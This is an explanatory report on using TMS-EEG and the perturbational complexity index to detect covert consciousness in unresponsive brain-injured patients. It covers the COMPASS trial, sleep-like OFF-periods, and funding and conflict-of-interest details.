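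The closest the Boston group has come to an answer is a single case. Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Brain Complexity in the Intensive Care Unit*, measured a critically ill patient soon after a brain injury. The other assessments suggested a vegetative state, but the team concluded that TMS-EEG may detect signs of consciousness that current advanced tests miss. For the reasons above, this does not refute the project's hypothesis, though it seems to go against it because the other tests did not support the signs from TMS-EEG. The term "covert brain complexity" is also more careful than "covert consciousness", because the team measured complexity.

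One patient can show that the test is feasible in intensive care, but not how often it works. Napolitani, Sarasso and colleagues had already described repeated TMS-EEG in a patient at an Italian neurological intensive care unit, so this was not the first attempt soon after an injury. The 2026 paper appeared four years after Edlow's project ended, and the foundation does not list it among the project's publications. Without a funding statement that names the foundation, there is no good reason to credit the case to its grant.

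### Testing PCI in intensive care

Most studies of PCI in patients have taken place weeks, months or years after the injury. In *Measuring Consciousness in the Intensive Care Unit*, Edlow, Fecchio and colleagues (2023) argued for using it much sooner, when signs of consciousness could help doctors predict recovery. Their co-authors included Massimini, Tononi and Christof Koch. Their main argument was that TMS-EEG could work in patients too badly injured to attempt an imagery task.

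Edlow and colleagues also described the obstacles. Testing each stimulation site takes around eight minutes, so they hoped to choose a good one in advance from brain scans instead of trying several. They also hoped to use the 19 electrodes of a standard clinical EEG instead of 64. Seizures are the most serious possible side effect. In a survey of more than 318,000 stimulation sessions, the risk was below 1 in 10,000, but researchers still need to find out whether it is as low soon after a severe brain injury. Edlow and colleagues also asked whether TMS-EEG would find more conscious patients than repeating the bedside examination. If not, hospitals would have little reason to buy the equipment.

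The COMPASS trial should help to answer these questions. It began on November 8, 2024, and its primary completion date is August 2029, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund the trial and awarded it $661,410 for 2024, according to NIH's grant summary of the same title. Researchers plan to enrol 120 adults in Boston and Madison who had a brain injury within the previous 28 days and do not follow commands. Doctors must be able to pause each patient's sedation for at least ten minutes.

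The researchers will compare TMS-EEG with a composite reference standard, which classifies each patient by the highest level of consciousness found in repeated bedside examinations, task-based EEG or task-based fMRI. Massachusetts General Hospital says the trial aims to show that TMS-EEG can detect 95% of the patients who count as conscious by this standard. The fMRI scan is optional, so the standard may misclassify a patient whose consciousness only fMRI would have detected.

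The trial should give a useful estimate of how many conscious patients TMS-EEG misses in intensive care. If, for example, the composite standard identified 60 conscious patients and TMS-EEG detected 57 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 86% to 99%. False positives are much harder to measure, because a patient who has a high PCI but fails all the other tests will look like a false positive even if the patient is conscious.

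The trial's other aim avoids this problem. The researchers will test whether TMS-EEG predicts disability six months after injury in patients in an acute vegetative state, allowing for age, coma score and type of injury. Accurate predictions could help doctors whatever PCI shows about consciousness. But some patients will probably die after doctors withdraw life support, and nobody can know how well those patients would have recovered.

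### No independent check on a high score

The central objection to using PCI to detect covert consciousness is that, in an unresponsive patient, nothing independent confirms that a high PCI indicates consciousness. Suppose a patient in a vegetative state has a PCI of 0.45 and fails every imagery task. The failure proves little, because most patients who visibly follow commands fail too. But a critic can fairly say that the team has found a complex brain response and assumed that the patient is conscious. Imagery tasks face a milder version of this objection, and *Covert Consciousness: Epistemic Limits of Its Definition and Detection*, by the Curing Coma Campaign Collaborators, argues that they too raise "a host of epistemological puzzles".

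The dreaming and ketamine recordings in the 2016 benchmark are the best evidence that PCI can detect consciousness in someone who shows no behaviour, because the people recorded could report their experiences afterwards.

The benchmark is less helpful about brain injury because everyone in its unconscious group was healthy. It shows that conscious people with brain injuries usually score high, but not that unconscious people with brain injuries score low. Aubinet and colleagues credit PCI with 100% specificity, meaning that it never classified an unconscious person as conscious, but that figure comes from healthy volunteers.

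Most people in a vegetative state scored low in both the 2016 study and the Moscow study by Sinitsyn and colleagues. If injured brains often gave complex responses without consciousness, we would expect more of these patients to score high. The low scores are indirect evidence against widespread false positives, but they can't show whether any one patient's high score is a false positive.

Later recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that a patient was conscious during the test. Across the two studies, most of the high-PCI patients with a known outcome later showed signs of consciousness, but this doesn't prove that they were already conscious when tested. A brain might regain its capacity for complex responses before consciousness returns, in which case PCI would predict recovery well but misclassify the patient at the time of the test. The same problem affects the imagery tasks. McDonough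 cites a 2019 Columbia University study in which 41% of intensive care patients who passed such a test were functionally independent within a year, compared with 10% of the others.

Patients' memories from the time of the test would come closer to an independent check. Michael Young, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told McDonough about a man who recovered and vividly recalled conversations from a time when nobody realised he was aware. McDonough does not say whether anyone had measured his PCI. Such accounts are scarce. Claassen and an international group of experts listed the lack of information about patients' experiences as a major gap in research on people who pass the imagery tasks. A lack of memories also wouldn't show that a patient had been unconscious, because the patient may have been conscious and remember nothing.

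Aubinet and colleagues accept that nobody can currently be certain whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. This concession is notable because two of the group, Koch and Massimini, have a financial stake in Intrinsic Powers, a company that aims to develop a device for assessing consciousness. Koch is also one of its executives. He thanked the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation for supporting the workshop behind the article and the article's publication.

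### Decisions about life support

About 70% of intensive care deaths from traumatic brain injury follow the withdrawal of life support, often within three days, according to McDonough. Massachusetts General Hospital describes the doctor's assessment of consciousness as the most significant factor in families' decisions. A high PCI or a successful imagery task could give a family a reason to wait. It could also lead staff to take more care over pain and what they say at the bedside, and strengthen the patient's case for a place in rehabilitation, which unresponsive patients often fail to get.

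A positive result does not settle whether treatment should continue. Edlow and colleagues point out that patients with covert consciousness may still die after leaving intensive care or remain severely disabled. Some people would want treatment if they were conscious, and others would find such a life unacceptable. Evidence of consciousness could even strengthen a family's wish to stop treatment if they believe the patient is suffering.

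A negative result should carry much less weight than a positive one. David Fischer, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told McDonough that current tests can show that some consciousness is present but cannot completely rule it out. In intensive care, a PCI below 0.31 could also reflect sedatives that have not yet worn off, though it may look decisive to a family. Aubinet and colleagues recommend that doctors speak plainly of "covert consciousness" when they find evidence of it, and say how confident they are and which test they used.

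Many families will have to decide before any of these tests can be done. In an international survey that Edlow and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of clinicians who care for these patients had access to advanced tests of consciousness. COMPASS accepts patients up to 28 days after their injury, and by then many families in other hospitals will already have decided.

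## Why the brain's response loses complexity, and where complexity is highest

In most patients in a vegetative state, the cortex still responds to a magnetic pulse, but the response is short and simple and PCI is low. Healthy people in deep sleep show much the same response, although their brains are undamaged. The Milan group thinks the same event cuts the response short in both cases.

### Silence after an input

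In deep sleep, cortical neurons that receive an input fire briefly and then fall silent for up to a few hundred milliseconds, a pause called an OFF-period. This happens partly because firing activates potassium currents, which make a neuron less likely to fire again. During wakefulness, activating systems in the brainstem keep these currents weak. Strong inhibition from other neurons can also cause OFF-periods. The neurons start firing again at largely random times, so the effects of the original input are lost.

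Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, looked for OFF-periods in 16 patients in a vegetative state who had their eyes open, and compared the patients with 20 healthy people, eight of whom they also recorded in deep sleep. Scalp electrodes can't detect the firing of single neurons, so the team looked for a slow wave combined with a drop in EEG activity above 20 cycles per second. Earlier recordings inside the brain had linked this combination to neuronal silence.

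The team found it in all 16 patients, at every site they stimulated, and never in awake healthy people. They also measured how long the response near the coil kept the same timing from one pulse to the next, which shows how long the pulse still controlled the response. The table gives average times after the pulse, in milliseconds. The timing results are for stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head.

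| | Vegetative state | Healthy, deep sleep | Healthy, awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast activity starts to drop | 103 | 127 | no drop |
| Response loses its consistent timing | 167 | 168 | 248 |
| PCI stops growing | 197 | — | 272 |

PCI also stopped growing sooner in patients whose OFF-period came sooner. The timing of the OFF-period accounted for about 46% of the variation in when PCI stopped growing.

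This fits the proposed mechanism well but does not prove it. All these measures come from the same EEG responses, so something else that weakened the response early could have affected them all. *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity* provides some separate support from a simulated network, in which the neurons' tendency to become less active after firing shaped the response to a stimulus and affected whether complex interactions developed between areas.

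Rosanova and colleagues had also selected patients with a PCI below 0.31. Their results help explain why PCI is low in these patients, but cannot show how common OFF-periods are among all patients in the vegetative state, some of whom have a high PCI.

An injury could cause OFF-periods by cutting the fibres that carry activating signals up from the brainstem, by depriving healthy cortex of excitatory input from other areas, or by shifting the balance between excitation and inhibition. Rosanova and colleagues could not separate these causes. Their funders included the European Union, public funders in Italy, Switzerland, Belgium and Brazil, the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation.

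### Sleep-like activity around an injury

OFF-periods also occur in people who are clearly conscious. Sarasso and colleagues (2020), in *Local sleep-like cortical reactivity in the awake brain after focal injury*, used TMS-EEG with 30 awake, conscious patients who had long-standing brain injuries from strokes or trauma. Near the injury, the pulse produced slow waves, OFF-periods and a less complex local response. Stimulating the opposite hemisphere produced a response as complex as in a normal waking brain.

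A person can therefore be conscious while one part of the cortex has OFF-periods. If the Milan group is right, consciousness depends on how much of the cortex is affected. The result is also a reason to test PCI at more than one site, since a conscious patient could have a low value near an injury and a high one elsewhere. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation lists the 2020 paper under one of its Milan projects.

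In *Focal lesions induce large-scale percolation of sleep-like intracerebral activity in awake humans* (2021), Russo, Pigorini and colleagues studied how far this activity spreads in 21 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. To reduce seizures, doctors used heat from the electrodes to destroy small pieces of tissue, each at most about 6 millimetres long. The researchers could compare recordings from the same electrodes before and after the damage, which is rarely possible with an accidental injury.

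Slow activity increased most within about 29 millimetres of the damage, nearly ten times the radius of the destroyed tissue. Some increases appeared as far as 60 millimetres away. Before the procedure, the team had stimulated the sites electrically to see which other areas responded. Far from the damage, the strength of an area's response predicted the increase in its slow activity, but distance alone did not clearly predict it.

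At about a tenth of the recording sites, slow activity reached the level of deep sleep. At these sites, slow waves rose from 7.6 to 13.5 per minute, compared with 23.2 during sleep, and fast activity dropped during the waves as it does in an OFF-period. Russo and colleagues excluded recordings with epileptic activity and found the same pattern in patients whose brain scans had shown no abnormality before the procedure. Their funders included the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, the European Union, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the James S. McDonnell Foundation.

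Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Studying the Effects of the Local Intrusion of Sleep-Like Dynamics* says that this spread leads to specific cognitive and motor deficits, but the 2021 study does not show that. Russo and colleagues did not test the patients' abilities before and after the procedure, and people who have it rarely develop noticeable deficits. The evidence linking sleep-like responses to symptoms is stronger in stroke. *Local Neuronal Sleep after Stroke*, which followed 40 patients with movement problems, found sleep-like responses in the damaged motor cortex early after the stroke and in a subgroup with severe problems.

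### Whether the loss can be reversed

Healthy brains stop producing OFF-periods when people wake up, so the Milan group thinks some patients could regain complex responses, and perhaps consciousness, without regrowing lost tissue. Rosanova and colleagues followed one patient who progressed within two weeks from a vegetative state to a minimally conscious state and then beyond it. Over the same period, the OFF-periods weakened and PCI rose to the level of healthy awake people. This shows that the loss of complexity can be temporary, but not that the end of the OFF-periods caused the recovery. The first test took place only 48 hours after doctors stopped sedating the patient, so traces of the drugs may have contributed to the low initial PCI.

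Experiments on slices of cortex provide more direct evidence about cause. Rosanova and colleagues cite a study in which drugs that reduced OFF-periods and increased excitation restored complex responses in the slices. This supports the link between OFF-periods and complexity, though experiments on slices can't show whether consciousness would also return.

Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2025), in *Reduction of sleep-like perilesional slow waves and clinical evolution after stroke*, tested 12 stroke patients on admission to rehabilitation and again at discharge, almost three months later on average. The slow wave near the injury shrank by about a quarter, and PCIst in the same area rose. Average stroke severity fell from 7.2 to 4.3 points on a standard scale, and patients whose slow waves shrank more tended to improve more. Ordinary EEG was less informative, because all 12 patients still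 had abnormal slow activity at discharge.

The patients received ordinary physical, speech and occupational therapy, and the study had no untreated group. They might have improved as much without therapy, so the study does not show that reducing OFF-periods helps patients. All of them were also conscious from the start. The funders included the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, the European Union and the Italian government.

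None of these studies shows that a treatment restores consciousness by reducing OFF-periods. Rosanova and colleagues list several treatments that had improved behaviour in individual patients, including the drugs amantadine and zolpidem, as well as electrical or ultrasound stimulation of the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals to the cortex. But in 2018 researchers had no reliable way to see how these treatments affected cortical circuits. In 2025, Sarasso and colleagues still described sleep-like activity as a possible target for rehabilitation. A convincing trial would need to show that a treatment reduced OFF-periods and that treated patients recovered better than untreated ones.

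Russo and colleagues suggest that slow waves may protect the brain soon after an injury and become harmful only if they persist, so suppressing them too early could do damage. Some causes of slow waves may also be permanent. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* describes awake patients in whom part of the cortex continued to produce sleep-like slow waves after surgeons had disconnected it from the rest of the brain. A drug is unlikely to replace those connections.

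Lutkenhoff and colleagues (2020), in *Subcortical atrophy correlates with the perturbational complexity index in patients with disorders of consciousness*, found that PCI correlates with shrinkage of structures beneath the cortex. This makes sense if the cortex needs those structures to stay out of a sleep-like state. It also suggests that low PCI partly reflects lost tissue, though a correlation cannot show how much. The foundation lists this paper under the same Milan project.

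### The front and the back of the cortex

If complexity is a sign of the capacity for consciousness, finding where it is highest may help show which parts of the cortex matter most. Neuroscientists disagree about this. According to global workspace theory, one of the main rivals of IIT, the front of the cortex plays an important role in making information available to the rest of the brain. Tononi and Christof Koch favour the back, which contains most of the sensory areas.

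Experiments on perception have trouble settling the dispute. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Neural Correlates of Conscious Perception* explains that participants usually have a task and must report what they perceive. Frontal activity may come from doing the task rather than from the experience, so the Milan group recorded responses to touch without asking for a report. Earlier research had divided such responses into a brief part and a sustained part, and linked the sustained part to areas where damage makes stroke patients miss some touches. These areas are in the parietal lobe, behind the frontal lobe. Supporters of the frontal view can reply that people may still notice and think about a touch they aren't asked to report.

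Measuring complexity avoids the problem of relying on reports, because the patient has no task. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Perturbational Atlas and Consciousness Hubs* describes a three-year Milan project to map complexity across the whole cortex. The project uses existing recordings from epilepsy patients whose doctors stimulated many sites through implanted electrodes. The team calculates PCIst from the responses. They estimated that about 80 patients and 1,200 stimulation sessions would cover the entire cortex.

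Preliminary results from 37 patients showed lower complexity during sleep than during wakefulness. The activity underlying the high complexity in wakefulness was more prominent towards the back of the brain. The three papers listed for the project cover how to calculate PCIst and how to combine stimulation inside the brain with scalp recordings, but not the finished atlas.

The preliminary result only modestly favours the back of the brain. An area may respond in a complex way because it has many connections, even if it contributes little to experience. PCIst was designed to distinguish brain states, so comparing areas within one awake brain is a new use of it. Rosanova and colleagues found OFF-periods after stimulating either the frontal or the parietal cortex, so the loss of complexity in their patients was not confined to the back.

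Epilepsy adds further uncertainty. Doctors place electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, so coverage is uneven and many electrodes are in or near abnormal tissue. Epileptic brains can produce slow waves during wakefulness, which Sheybani, Vivekananda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Wake slow waves in focal human epilepsy impact network activity and cognition*. Sevak, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Direct intracranial EEG evidence for a local breakdown in normal sleep homeostasis*, also report abnormal sleep regulation where seizures start, based on 16 patients. These problems affect comparisons between the front and back of the brain more than comparisons between sleep and wakefulness. The same electrodes record both sleep and wakefulness, but a difference between front and back could reflect which areas were diseased.

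Patrick Purdon's anesthesia project in Boston approached the question of location differently, by following the brain as the drug dose increased. Propofol strengthens inhibition and, at surgical doses, produces slow waves across the scalp. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* describes how these waves limit cortical firing to short bursts separated by longer silences, much like OFF-periods, and presents this as one factor in the loss of consciousness under the drug.

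*Broadband slow-wave modulation in posterior and anterior cortex tracks distinct states* (Stephen, Hotan and colleagues, 2020) examined where the slow waves make brain activity at many frequencies rise and fall. This happened first over the back of the cortex and reached the front at higher doses of anesthetic. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation says the result implies that an anesthetic can disrupt the processing of sensations at one dose and the awareness of them at another.

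This finding supports the posterior view if people lose consciousness when the back of the brain is affected, but it supports the frontal view if they are only less responsive until the waves reach the front. Deciding between the two would require knowing what people experienced at each dose. The foundation lists the 2020 paper under Purdon's project.

### Complexity and thermodynamic equilibrium

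Researchers can measure PCI only by stimulating the brain. Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, asked whether activity recorded without stimulation contains similar information. They used the fluctuation-dissipation theorem from physics. In a system at thermodynamic equilibrium, natural fluctuations are enough to predict the system's response to a small push. Living brains violate this rule because they constantly use energy, and the size of the violation shows how far their activity is from equilibrium.

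The team first fitted a simple model to each recording:

dx/dt = Ax + noise

Here x is the activity of all the brain regions and A contains the strength of each region's influence on the others. The team assumed that the noise had the same properties in every region. The model is then at equilibrium only if the influence between every pair of regions is equally strong in both directions. They gave the model a small simulated push and compared its response with the one expected at equilibrium.

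They applied this to eight mice at three depths of anesthesia, 15 healthy people before and during anesthesia, and 17 patients with disorders of consciousness. In all three groups, recordings with larger violations tended to have higher PCI, with rank correlations of 0.68, 0.84 and 0.60 (1 would mean that both measures ranked every recording in the same order). Like PCI, the violations remained large under ketamine and were smaller under propofol and xenon.

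In the mice and the healthy people, the two measures remained correlated after the team controlled for the depth or presence of anesthesia. This suggests that they don't correlate only because both change with consciousness. The evidence from the patients is weaker, because predictions for people left out of the analysis were less accurate.

The new measure's main practical advantage is that it needs only an ordinary EEG recording. It separated minimally conscious patients from those in a vegetative state almost perfectly, and it followed CRS-R scores more closely than PCI did (0.74 compared with 0.57). Matching behaviour closely is encouraging, but it is also a concern because the test is meant to find consciousness that behaviour does not show. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect responsiveness. It also did not reliably separate the diagnoses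 in a further group of nine patients whose brains had been severely deprived of oxygen.

The study adds a possible link between PCI and a broader physical property of brain activity, but it does not measure the brain's heat or energy use. The violations come from a simplified model, and different assumptions about noise could change them. The funders included the European Research Council and public bodies in Spain, Italy, Argentina and Denmark, but the paper does not mention the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation. Three of the paper's authors, Massimini, Simone Sarasso and Michele Colombo, are named on a patent application for assessing consciousness. Sarasso also advises Massimini's company, Intrinsic Powers.
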